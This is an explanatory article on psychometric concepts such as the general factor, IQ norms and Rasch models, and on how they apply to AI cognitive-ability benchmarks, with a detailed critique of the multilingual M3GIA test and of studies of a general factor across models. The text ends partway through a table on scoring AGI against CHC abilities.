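# Cognitive-ability benchmarks for multimodal and multilingual AI models, and the limits of comparing them with children's tests

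## What a test of cognitive ability measures, and what an age norm is

Cognitive-ability benchmarks for AI are sets of test questions based on human intelligence tests or on the tasks that developmental psychologists give to children. The models tested are mostly multimodal, meaning they are language models that take images, and sometimes video or sound, as input along with text. The scores usually come with a human comparison, given as a percentage of the adult average, an IQ or an age. For example, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) reported that the best model tested did better than three-year-olds on a set of visual puzzles and about 20 points worse than six-year-olds.

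Whether that result means the model sees about as well as a four-year-old depends on what the puzzles measure in a child and whether they measure the same thing in a model. Psychologists have studied the first question for more than a century, and most of the vocabulary for the second comes from them.

### From scores to abilities

Psychologists can't observe an ability directly, so to learn how well a child reasons, they give the child reasoning problems and infer the ability from the number of right answers. They call the ability the construct and distinguish it from the score, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the construct.

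Much of the case for inferring general abilities from scores rests on correlations. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, examined six measures of children's performance and found that every pair correlated positively. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, as one might expect, but even mathematics and pitch discrimination, which are unlikely to be taught in the same lesson, correlated at 0.45. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and it has appeared in almost every battery of mental tests since.

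Factor analysis is a way of summarising a table of correlations with fewer numbers. In the simplest version the analyst supposes that each person has a standing on one unobserved variable, g (the general factor), and that a score on any test is part g and part something peculiar to that test, luck included:

score on test j = (loading of test j) × g + remainder

A test's loading is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that shows how strongly the test depends on g. If two tests had only g in common, their correlation would equal the product of their loadings (with all scores on a standard scale). Spearman's table comes fairly close to this. The loadings of classics and French are 0.958 and 0.882, which multiply to 0.84, and the observed correlation is 0.83. For mathematics and pitch, the product is 0.50 and the observed correlation is 0.45. In practice, the analyst starts from the correlations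 and searches for the loadings that best reproduce them, so that here six loadings summarize fifteen correlations.

A single general factor, g, rarely explains all the correlations between tests. A Scottish sample took a version of the Wechsler adult scale, which belongs to the most widely used family of IQ tests. Scores on block design (copying a pattern with coloured blocks) and object assembly (a kind of jigsaw) correlated at 0.58, but the two tests' loadings on g imply a correlation of only 0.39. The tests share something that vocabulary and arithmetic lack, presumably skill with shapes, so the analyst adds another factor to represent it.

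The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory is what came out of decades of analyses like this; John Carroll alone reworked 461 data sets. It arranges human abilities in three layers. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives the usual count: more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, about eight broad abilities in the middle, and g on top. Induction, for instance, is a narrow ability that *Intelligence across humans and machines* places under fluid reasoning, while knowledge of word meanings belongs under acquired knowledge. The middle layer is the one that builders of AI benchmarks borrow from most. Its membership varies somewhat from author to author, but these are the abilities that recur:

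| Broad ability | What it covers | A typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving unfamiliar problems | Choose the piece that completes a pattern of shapes |
| Acquired knowledge (Gc) | Words and facts a person has learned | Explain what a word means |
| Visual-spatial processing (Gv) | Perceiving shapes and turning them in the mind | Copy a design with blocks |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Numbers and mathematical procedures | Solve an arithmetic problem |
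| Reading and writing (Grw) | Understanding and producing text | Answer questions about a passage |
| Working memory (Gwm) | Holding information in mind while using it | Repeat a string of digits backwards |
| Long-term learning and retrieval (Gl, Gr) | Storing information and getting it back later | Recall which name went with which picture |
| Auditory processing (Ga) | Telling sounds apart, speech included | Recognise a word through noise |
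| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing simple things fast | Match symbols to digits against the clock |

The name CHC suggests more agreement than Horn and Carroll ever had. McGrew, who worked with both, recounts in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) that a test author, Richard Woodcock, brokered the label in 1999 for practical reasons, and that both men were later unhappy with what it implied. Horn held that g is a statistical abstraction with no real ability behind it. Carroll thought it might well reflect something biological, although he conceded in print that it could be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew now prefers to speak of CHC theories, in the plural. CHC therefore gives a benchmark better support for its choice of broad abilities than for the claim that a general intelligence exists and that a single number captures it.

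### What g is a fact about

The general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in intelligence test scores, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Variance here means differences among people, which matters when the test taker is a machine.

Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, argue that g is a source of differences between people and that treating it as a mechanism inside each person is a category mistake. They compare g to birth weight, differences in which may contribute to later differences in health, athletic ability and survival. If nobody could weigh babies, a factor analysis of those outcomes might still recover birth weight as a common cause, but that would not mean each person contains a birth-weight mechanism that produces health and athletic ability.

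*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) also gives direct evidence that the structure found between people does not carry over to the individual. In the study, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 worked through nine tasks on about 100 separate days, which allowed correlations to be computed both across people, as Spearman did, and across days within one person. A person's nine scores rose and fell together only weakly from day to day, whereas they should do so strongly if g were a single capacity that worked better on some days than on others. The general factor was much less prominent within persons than between them, and the pattern of correlations differed from one person to the next.

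Positive correlations also don't require a general ability. On the sampling account, which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* traces to Thomson and Thorndike in the early twentieth century, any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and this overlap alone makes their scores correlate. For example, a reasoning test and a memory test may both need sustained attention. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) sets out a modern version in which g is a result of correlated performance, not an explanation for it. Researchers have not agreed on which account is right.

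Researchers cannot find a general factor in one AI model's scores, however many tests it takes, because a factor is calculated from differences among test takers. They can find one in scores from a few dozen models, but it will describe how those particular models differ. It need not be the human g, because models differ in size and quantity of training data, and either could raise every score at once.

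### Norms, IQs and age equivalents

To judge whether a raw score of 26 right answers out of 40 is good for a child, a psychologist needs an age norm, which is the distribution of scores in a representative sample of children of the same age. Buros, an American centre that reviews published tests, asks for a sample of adequate size that represents the intended test takers in age, gender, ethnicity and any other characteristic related to the score. For example, Schmank and colleagues report that the sample for the Hungarian edition of the Wechsler adult scale had 1,112 people aged 12 to 90 and matched the census on age, region, type of settlement, education and gender.

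With norms in hand, the psychologist converts the raw score on each subtest into a scaled score, which places the child within the age group. (Wechsler subtests use a scale with mean 10 and standard deviation 3.) The scaled scores add up to a total, and a second table turns the total into an IQ, on a scale where the age group's mean is 100 and its standard deviation 15. An IQ is therefore a deviation score. To find how many standard deviations a score S lies from the mean, one computes

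z = (S − 100) / 15

so an IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above average for the age. About two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, and roughly 2 percent above 130.

The same raw score can give very different IQs at different ages. Suppose that on a 40-item pattern test the average seven-year-old gets 20 right and the average 13-year-old 32, with a standard deviation of 5 at both ages, and that IQ is calculated from this test alone. A seven-year-old with 26 right is 6 points above the mean, so z = 6/5 = 1.2 and the IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.2 = 118. A 13-year-old with 26 right is 6 points below the mean, so z = −1.2 and the IQ is 82. The seven-year-old has done better than almost nine in ten children of the same age, while the 13-year-old has done worse than almost nine in ten.

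IQ was originally calculated by dividing a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplying by 100. Mental age was an age equivalent, the age at which the average child gets the same raw score. If the average in the invented test rises by 2 points a year, a raw score of 26 has an age equivalent of 10. The old formula then gives the seven-year-old 100 × 10/7 = 143 and the 13-year-old 100 × 10/13 = 77. Neither figure matches the deviation score, because the ratio does not depend on how widely scores vary among children of the same age.

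Modern IQ tests no longer use the ratio, but age equivalents are still in use, and nearly all claims that a model performs like a child of some age are age equivalents. They have well-known weaknesses. Scores usually vary widely within an age compared with the growth from one year to the next. In the invented test, about two thirds of ten-year-olds score between 21 and 31, which are the average scores at ages 7½ and 12½. Many seven- and twelve-year-olds therefore also score within the usual range for ten-year-olds. Growth also slows in adolescence, so one more right answer can raise the age equivalent by a year or more. And an age equivalent is only the age at which a total score is average, so it doesn't show whether the test taker solved the same items that children of that age solve.

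Unlike a child, a model has no age, so anyone who wants to give it an IQ has to first pick an age group to compare it with. In the example above, that choice alone changes the result from 118 to 82.

### Item difficulty and the Rasch model

Totals hide which items a test taker got right. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, recovers some of that information by placing people and items on one scale. The Rasch model is the simplest of the family. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, whose benchmark compares models with children aged 5 to 12, give it as

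P(correct) = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

where θ is the person's ability and δ the item's difficulty. When the two are equal the chance of a right answer is one half. A child with θ = 1 who meets an item with δ = 0 has exp(1) = 2.72, and 2.72/3.72 is a 73 percent chance. On a harder item with δ = 2 the same child's chance falls to 27 percent. Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing, which Tan and colleagues include. With four options and a floor of one quarter, the 27 percent becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27, or about 45 percent.

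Children can answer different questions and still be compared. In the LEVANTE tasks, software picks items to suit each child's estimated level, which keeps young children from getting frustrated and older ones from getting bored. Because the older children get harder items, percent correct is useless for comparing them with the younger ones. The ability estimate θ can be used instead because it accounts for the difficulty of the items each child answered.

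The Rasch formula assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for everyone, so an item that is harder for one child must be harder for all of them. Suppose a test has ten easy items (δ = −2) and ten hard ones (δ = 2), and a test taker gets ten right overall. The Rasch estimate is θ = 0, and at that level the formula predicts 8.8 right answers among the easy items and 1.2 among the hard ones. A child who gets nine easy items and one hard item right fits this prediction well. An AI model that gets five of each right receives the same θ, which overstates its performance on the easy items and understates it on the hard ones. This limitation matters in practice because a common complaint about AI models is that they do well on problems people find difficult but fail on problems people find trivial.

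### Validity, invariance and task demands

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. It is a property of the interpretation, so the same test can be valid under one interpretation and invalid under another. If a girl who moved from Colombia to Canada six months ago gets a low score on an English vocabulary test, the score is probably a fair measure of her English. But it greatly underestimates her acquired knowledge, because she knows thousands of Spanish words that the test doesn't cover.

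Practice can also reduce a test's validity. Schmiedek and colleagues correlated scores on their working-memory tasks with reasoning scores from an established intelligence test. Before 100 days of practice, the correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, depending on how fast the items appeared. Afterwards they ranged from 0.50 to 0.68, and the drop was statistically significant in two of the three speed conditions. Presumably people had learned skills specific to the tasks, so their scores reflected general reasoning less. Training an AI model on thousands of similar puzzles is practice on a far larger scale, so there is reason to expect a similar effect. Contamination, where the test items or near copies are in the training data, is a worse problem because the model may simply be recalling answers.

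Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the construct in the same way in both. Two people of equal ability should have the same probability of any given score, whichever group they belong to. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* notes that the premises behind this become questionable when a test leaves the setting in which it was developed, such as when the culture changes. If a vocabulary test is translated from English into Spanish, equal scores in the two versions show equal vocabularies only if the Spanish items are, on the whole, as hard for Spanish-speaking children as the English items are for English-speaking children.

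Psychologists say an item shows differential item functioning when people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Few English-speaking seven-year-olds know the word "edifice", but the Spanish "edificio" is the everyday word for a building. In a Rasch model, the item might have a difficulty of δ = 2 in English and δ = −1 in Spanish. A child of ability θ = 0 would then have a 12 percent chance of answering correctly in English and a 73 percent chance in Spanish. Analysts look for such items by matching people from the two groups on overall ability and comparing their success on each item. Total scores can still be comparable if a test has a few of these items, especially if some favour one group and some the other, but not if most favour the same group. For *M3GIA*, an intelligence test for models in six languages, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) collected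 culture-bound questions from native sources instead of translating them. This avoids problems like "edifice", but the versions then have fewer items in common, and showing that they are equally hard requires separate evidence.

Task demands are whatever a test requires besides the ability it targets. A three-year-old may see which path leads out of a maze and still fail if the examiner wants the answer in words. Chen and colleagues cite developmental research which found that children draw solutions before they can put them into words. A spoken-answer test would then underrate the child's vision. Letting the child trace the path with a finger would lower the demand, and might change the score without any change in what the child sees.

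### How a model takes a test

A child looks at a picture, hears a question and points to an answer. When a model takes the test, software first resizes the image (to 512 by 512 pixels in LEVANTE-bench). In most current designs, an encoder then divides the image into small patches and converts them into tokens, which are lists of numbers that the model processes together with the text tokens. Fine detail can be lost in these steps. The text prompt contains the question, the lettered answer options and instructions on how to reply.

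The model produces its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers therefore ask each question repeatedly. Tan and colleagues put every item to every model at least ten times and shuffled the options between runs, since a model may be biased towards a particular letter. Chen and colleagues averaged over three runs. A model's result on an item is thus a proportion, such as seven out of ten, whereas a child normally answers once.

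Prompts add task demands of their own. Tan and colleagues wanted replies in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read, but they let the smallest models reply with a single letter because those models could not produce JSON reliably. Otherwise, the models would have lost marks for vocabulary and reasoning because of formatting errors. In a preliminary study, the team also found that more elaborate prompts helped larger models and often hurt smaller ones, and that telling models below about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to reason step by step frequently lowered their accuracy. They used one minimal prompt for all the main experiments, which is fair in one sense but probably does not get the best performance from every model.

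Repeated runs of one model also yield a standard deviation, which measures how much the model's score varies between attempts. This is easily confused with the standard deviation in a norm table, such as the 15 points of the IQ scale, which measures how much people of the same age differ from one another. Testing one model ten times provides no more information about those differences than testing one child ten times would.

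## M3GIA: an intelligence test in six languages

Song and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba and Westlake University in China, built M3GIA much as publishers build intelligence tests for people. With help from psychologists, they picked broad abilities from CHC theory, collected several kinds of question for each and tried the questions on people. They then fitted a factor model that turns a test taker's answers into one score for general intelligence, or g. In June 2024 they reported results for 24 multimodal models. They concluded that the best models had reached the bottom of the human range in English, but not in the other five languages. They also concluded that g "has also emerged in large models".

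M3GIA's accuracy figures are a useful record of what models could do in 2024, but its comparison between languages is much less reliable. Its evidence for g in models is very weak, although larger studies find strong correlations among models' scores.

### The questions

M3GIA has 300 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Korean. Of the 1,800 questions, 1,200 come with an image. The questions fall into 18 types, with the same number of each type in every language.

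| Ability | Question types, with the number in each language |
|---|---|
| Acquired knowledge (Gc) | General information (20), vocabulary (15), logos (15) |
| Visual-spatial processing (Gv) | Rotating and assembling shapes (30), picture recognition (15), positions of objects in real scenes (15) |
| Reading and writing (Grw) | Reading passages (15), passages with picture answers (10), comics (15) |
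| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Mathematical facts (25), algebra (15), geometry (10), everyday problems (10) |
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Number series (20), finding the odd one out (20), Raven's matrices (10), syllogisms (20), everyday reasoning (20) |

Parts of the test are carefully designed. In one picture-recognition question, the test taker sees a coffee cup and has to find the two matching cups among five. All five are cups, so remembering the word "cup" doesn't help. To check that the images mattered, Song and colleagues removed them and tested GPT-4V again. Its accuracy fell from 60.7 to 36.6 percent overall and from 48.0 to 23.9 percent on the visual-spatial questions, where guessing among four options would give about 25 percent.

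Models may well have seen some of the questions in training, because the answers to 1,170 of the 1,800 came from the internet.

The team left out memory, processing speed and hearing. They argue that a model's memory and speed depend heavily on technology outside the model, such as a database that it can search. They postponed hearing tests because few models at the time took sound as input. Leaving out memory looks sensible in light of a later benchmark, *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In one of its memory tests, the test taker has to recall which number went with which picture, and GPT-4o scored 100 percent. Yuan and colleagues concede that such a test measures whether a model attends to the right part of its input.

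Still, the omissions narrow what "general" can mean. The fifth edition of the Stanford–Binet, an established intelligence test, also covers five abilities. Four match M3GIA's, but the Stanford–Binet tests working memory where M3GIA tests reading and writing. This substitution helps the models, because they came closest to people on reading.

### Native and translated questions

Song and colleagues used one set of questions for matrices, number series and other tasks that don't depend on culture, and translated it into all six languages. Little can go wrong in this translation, since only the instructions change. They took culture-bound material from native sources, with reading passages from school exercises in the six countries and algebra and geometry questions from real exam papers. Native speakers wrote or reviewed the wording, and trials with ten volunteers per language led to 28 revisions.

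Native sourcing means a Korean respondent doesn't have to identify American logos, but it also makes scores harder to compare across languages because the questions differ. Suppose the Korean exam papers contain harder algebra than the French ones. A model would then do worse in Korean even if it understood both languages equally well. People would do worse too, so comparing the model with people in the same language corrects for some of this. But the correction works only if the Korean and French respondents are equally able, and if harder questions are harder for people and models to the same degree.

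The translated questions could have supplied a better link. Matrices and number series account for 30 of the 300 questions in each language. If French and English respondents did equally well on those 30, and the French did better on everything else, the native French questions would probably be easier. An analyst could then adjust for the difference, or put all six versions on one scale with a Rasch model. Song and colleagues instead analysed each language separately. (LEVANTE-bench relies on translated tasks.)

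### How the General Intelligence Accuracy score works

The summary score is called General Intelligence Accuracy, or GIA. Song and colleagues first paid 80 people per language to answer all 300 questions online in their native language, with higher pay for more right answers. To catch careless respondents, they included instructions such as "Please select option B" and excluded anyone who failed more than two of them.

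Each person's accuracy on the 18 question types, converted to z-scores, went into a confirmatory factor analysis. In this kind of analysis the researcher decides in advance which scores depend on which factor, and software then finds the loadings. Here each question type depends on one broad ability, and each broad ability depends on general intelligence:

score on question type = loading × broad ability + remainder

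broad ability = loading × general intelligence + remainder

The fitted model can then be used in reverse, to estimate general intelligence from the 18 scores. With the usual methods, the estimate is a weighted sum of the scores, and question types with high loadings tend to get larger weights.

To score an AI model, Song and colleagues averaged its results over five runs. According to their repository, the user then enters the number of right answers for each question type into a spreadsheet and runs a program containing the human factor model for the test language. Each of the six languages has its own program because the questions differ. Finally, they expressed each result as a percentage of the average human score in the same language.

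### What the models scored

The table gives the percentage of right answers for people and for the three strongest models.

| | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.6 | 77.5 |
| Acquired knowledge | 79.1 | 75.8 | 72.3 | 74.8 |
| Quantitative knowledge | 65.4 | 60.8 | 42.8 | 46.4 |
| Fluid reasoning | 69.7 | 54.3 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
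| Visual-spatial processing | 81.1 | 53.8 | 46.3 | 52.4 |
| Overall | 76.9 | 62.4 | 59.8 | 59.2 |

All three models scored close to people in reading and not far below them in knowledge. The largest gap was in visual-spatial processing, at 27 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35 for GPT-4o. The second-largest was in fluid reasoning for Gemini and, by a small margin, in mathematics for GPT-4o.

Within the fluid-reasoning score, GPT-4o almost matched people on deduction (59.2 against 60.0) but was far behind on induction (58.0 against 86.8), which includes the matrices. In one matrix problem, it reasoned sensibly from a misreading of the picture, in which it placed a black square at the bottom of a line instead of the top. Song and colleagues attribute errors like this to the model's vision. If they are right, seeing the figure clearly is a task demand of the matrix test, and the induction gap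 is partly a gap in perception.

The GIA scores by language look like this, with the percentage of the human mean in brackets.

| | English | Chinese | French | Spanish | Portuguese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.01 | 16.69 | 19.52 | 16.22 | 16.00 | 18.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.85 (86.5) | 11.46 (68.7) | 12.37 (63.3) | 13.12 (80.9) | 12.80 (80.0) | 13.01 (72.1) |
| GPT-4V | 12.61 (78.8) | 10.95 (65.6) | 13.83 (70.8) | 14.04 (86.5) | 12.12 (75.8) | 12.25 (67.9) |
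| Mini-Gemini-34B | 11.00 (68.7) | 9.96 (59.7) | 12.75 (65.3) | 11.52 (71.0) | 9.45 (59.1) | 10.69 (59.2) |

GPT-4V's raw score is higher in French (13.83) than in English (12.61), but its score as a percentage of the human mean is higher in English (78.8 percent of 16.01) than in French (70.8 percent of 19.52). Whether GPT-4V is better in English or French therefore depends on why the human mean is so high in French. There are at least three possible reasons: the French respondents may have been more able, the French questions may have been easier, or the French factor model may use a different scale. A factor has no natural unit, so the analyst has to choose one, for example by setting one of the loadings to 1. One point of GIA in French therefore need not equal one point in English.

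Dividing by the human mean cancels a difference in units, but it leaves the other two problems in place and assumes that zero means the same thing in every language. The six factor models also weight the question types differently. Neither the raw nor the normalised scores can therefore support the claim that models are more intelligent in English. The normalised scores don't fit that claim well either, since GPT-4V scores 86.5 in Spanish, the same as GPT-4o in English. Comparisons of models within one language are more reliable because the questions, the respondents and the scale are the same.

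A normalised score of 78.8 also isn't an IQ, though it looks like one, because it doesn't account for how much people's scores vary. The old mental-age formula had the same flaw. GPT-4V scored 3.40 points below the English human mean. If the standard deviation among the English respondents were 2 points, GPT-4V would be 1.7 standard deviations below average, with an IQ of about 75. If it were 4 points, the IQ would be about 87, but the ratio would still be 78.8.

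Ratios also need a meaningful zero. Adding 10 points to every English GIA score would change nothing about anyone's performance, but it would raise GPT-4V's ratio from 78.8 to 86.9. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the general point that scoring 6 out of 10 doesn't make someone 50 percent better at maths than a person who scores 4. On M3GIA, a test taker who guesses every answer gets about 25 percent right, which is about a third of the human average of 76.9. LLaVA-1.6-7B's normalised score of 32.9 in Korean may therefore reflect almost no ability.

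### Does M3GIA show a general factor in models?

The argument that models have a general ability factor rests on the same kind of evidence as Spearman's. Models that did well on one ability tended to do well on the others, which Song and colleagues call "winner takes all". Among the commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Pro came first on four of the five abilities and GPT-4V came second on all five. Among the large open models, InternVL came first on all five. If this pattern is good evidence in children, it seems arbitrary to dismiss it in models.

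Song and colleagues' second piece of evidence is that the models' GIA scores, computed with a factor model fitted only to human data, correlated above 0.93 with the models' overall accuracy. (A figure in the paper gives 0.93 as the squared correlation, which would make the correlation about 0.96.) They infer that the cognitive structure of models resembles that of people, at least to some extent.

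The trouble with this correlation is that it could hardly have been low. GIA is a weighted sum of 18 scores, and overall accuracy is another weighted sum of the same 18. Suppose that the 18 scores were completely unrelated to one another and equally spread out. Let one sum give them all a weight of 1, and let the other give nine of them a weight of 1 and nine a weight of 3. The correlation between two such sums is the sum of the products of their weights, divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squared weights:

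36 / √(18 × 90) = 0.89

So even with no general factor, the two sums correlate at 0.89. If each pair of question types correlates at 0.1, the figure rises to 0.96, and at 0.5 it is 0.99. Random positive weights would produce about as high a correlation as weights from human data. The correlation would be low only if the factor model gave some question types large negative weights or put nearly all the weight on one or two of them.

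This arithmetic slightly supports using GIA as a summary of performance, since even badly estimated weights would rank the models in nearly the same order. But it also means that the result provides almost no evidence about whether models and people share a cognitive structure. Testing that would require fitting the same factor structure to the models' own scores and checking whether the loadings match, and 24 models are far too few for this.

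The "winner takes all" pattern is better evidence, though some of the correlation between abilities comes from the scoring, because many questions count towards more than one ability. Questions about comics, for instance, count towards both reading and visual-spatial processing, so a model that understands comics scores higher on both. Of the 110 questions per language that count towards visual-spatial processing, 50 also count towards another ability.

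The models' size and training data are an obvious explanation for the rest of the pattern. The 24 models ranged from Fuyu-8B, which was right 25.1 percent of the time, probably by guessing, to large companies' best systems. InternVL, which beat the other large open models, had an image encoder of 6 billion parameters, while the others had encoders of 0.3 to 0.6 billion.

Some of the evidence for this explanation comes from Song and colleagues' own experiments. They trained five models with the same image encoder and multimodal training data, but built on Qwen language models of different sizes, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The largest had a higher GIA than the smallest in all six languages. In English the normalised scores, from smallest to largest, were 45.8, 53.4, 52.8, 66.1 and 72.9. The team suggested that the jump between the third and fourth models might mark a threshold at which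 general intelligence emerges. The French scores were 41.0, 46.0, 46.9, 49.3 and 52.2, with hardly any jump at that point, so the threshold may well be an accident of the English results.

None of this rules out a general factor, since a factor can exist even if its cause is known. But the paper also describes the factor as one that "simultaneously governs" a variety of abilities, which is a claim about how each model works. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects to this kind of reasoning in AI research generally. It argues that researchers assume g is a cause of people's abilities, which is disputed, and then look for the same cause in machines.

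The factor model is also based on little human data. According to the appendix, data from 60 people were used to build the model and data from the other 20 to check it. With 18 question types, five broad abilities and a general factor, the model has about 40 loadings and variances to estimate from 153 correlations. With 60 people, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.59. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which applies factor analysis to AI models, treats more than 100 cases as a requirement. The check on the remaining 20 people doesn't help much, because it correlated their GIA with their overall accuracy, and these are again two sums of the same scores.

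It is also unclear how many languages the procedure covered. The main text describes 480 respondents in six languages, but the appendix describes factor models only for Chinese, English, Portuguese and Korean. The results nevertheless include human means and model scores for the other two languages, French and Spanish. The appendix also calls the benchmark MarcoBench, so the passage most likely comes from an earlier draft. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their human data are limited and that they can't yet explain what causes "winner takes all".

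### What larger studies of models have found

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) started with 3,862 language models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They analyzed the models' scores on 12 text-only tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance.

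Better measurement explains some of the difference from people. Many of these tests have hundreds or thousands of questions, and models don't get tired, so luck affects the scores less. For the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

Ilić and Gignac had also planned to fit a CHC model, with four broad abilities under a general factor, to the AI models' own scores, a test for which M3GIA was too small. The attempt failed because the best-fitting solution gave two of the broad abilities negative variances, which is impossible. They settled on a model with a general factor and one smaller factor that merged knowledge with reading. Fluid reasoning and mathematics did not form factors of their own. This counts against the idea that AI models share the human structure of abilities, but not decisively, because none of the tests was spatial and two of the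 three meant to measure fluid reasoning were really mathematics tests.

Scores on the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 across models, a particularly unhuman pattern. The tests covered law, business ethics and philosophy; medicine and health; and a mixture that included marketing and computer security. People specialise, so a good lawyer may know little medicine, whereas a model trained on a large part of the internet learns both. Model size probably matters here too, since the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and most of the gain came below 10 billion parameters.

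Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor is intelligence or achievement. On the view they discuss, intelligence shows in solving new problems, and a model trained on an enormous amount of text may be applying what it has already learned. They cite a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts in human intelligence would write a new battery of IQ tests, and in the harder version of the challenge, the programmers could not add anything to the program after seeing the tests. M3GIA's results fit the achievement interpretation fairly well, since models were nearly level with people on knowledge and reading and well behind on unfamiliar figures, though poor visual perception would produce some of the same pattern.

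Studies disagree about how many factors there are. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* used 156 models and ten benchmarks and found one factor, which explained 75 percent of the variance. It interprets this result as a sign that many of the benchmarks measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to changes in which models researchers test and to benchmarks that are too narrow.

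The choice of models matters because a wide range of quality raises every correlation. The research group Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates such figures.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first principal component (a close relative of the general factor) explained 90 percent of the variance. Krakauer then subtracted the estimated rise in each benchmark's scores with release date and repeated the analysis. The component still explained 77 percent, so steady progress over time accounts for only part of the correlation between scores. But release date is a rough proxy for model size and training data, because two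 models released in the same month can differ enormously in both. Krakauer notes that shared training data could also make the scores correlate. Companies' habit of optimising for well-known benchmarks could have the same effect.

The general component may also be weakening. On four of the benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The second figure is based on only four models, so it is weak evidence of a decline.

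Krakauer also removes the general component to look for specialisation. The remaining correlations between the five benchmarks average −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs that the general component had masked. I would expect removing the component to produce almost the same average through arithmetic alone.

When five benchmarks load about equally on a common factor, the remainders for each model sum to roughly zero, which forces their average correlation to about −1/4. The pairs that still correlate positively are more informative. Competition mathematics correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlates with writing short programs (0.53).

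The evidence is thinner for multimodal models. *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found in a preliminary analysis that captioning images and answering questions about them load mostly on one factor. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weak second component, of borderline significance, that separates models good at acting as agents from models good at vision and perhaps mathematics. If vision varies partly independently of other abilities, a single score will hide the ability on which M3GIA's models were furthest behind people.

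A strong general factor (g) does not necessarily have a single cause, in models or in people. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) compares g to physical fitness, which comes from a set of things that depend on one another.

### Later models

M3GIA's scores are now mainly of historical interest. Its repository has code for scoring new models but no leaderboard of their results. The closest substitute is VisFactor, a benchmark by Yuan and colleagues that adapts 20 visual subtests from an established battery published in 1976. Like M3GIA, it tests mental rotation and finding the rule behind a set of figures. GPT-4o scored 21.4 percent on VisFactor, while 31 university students averaged 78.8 percent. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 55.9 percent, which narrowed the gap from 57 points to 23. Most of that gain came after late 2025, when GPT-5.1 scored 30.2 percent.

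These numbers don't convert into M3GIA scores, because Yuan and colleagues ask several variants of each question and score them so that a guesser gets about 3 percent, compared with 25 percent on M3GIA. The numbers still suggest that newer models are much better at visual-spatial tasks than the 2024 gap implies. Running those models on M3GIA would not settle this, because its questions have been public since 2024 and may be in their training data.

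## Scoring general intelligence against a list of human abilities

M3GIA takes broad abilities from CHC theory and uses a factor model to weight each kind of question. A simpler approach is to test an AI model on each ability in the theory's list, award points and add them up. The total serves as a measure of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly a person's range of abilities.

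*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by the CHC theorist Kevin McGrew, is the main proposal of this kind. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its abilities and its skill at each, and it gives GPT-4 a score of 27 percent and GPT-5 a score of 57 percent. Both totals depend heavily on which abilities are on the list and how the scores are combined. The scores for individual abilities are more informative. For example, both models score zero in long-term memory storage.

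### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of CHC theory with 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical and sensory ones, such as touch, smell and bodily movement, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. They arranged the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each.

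| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
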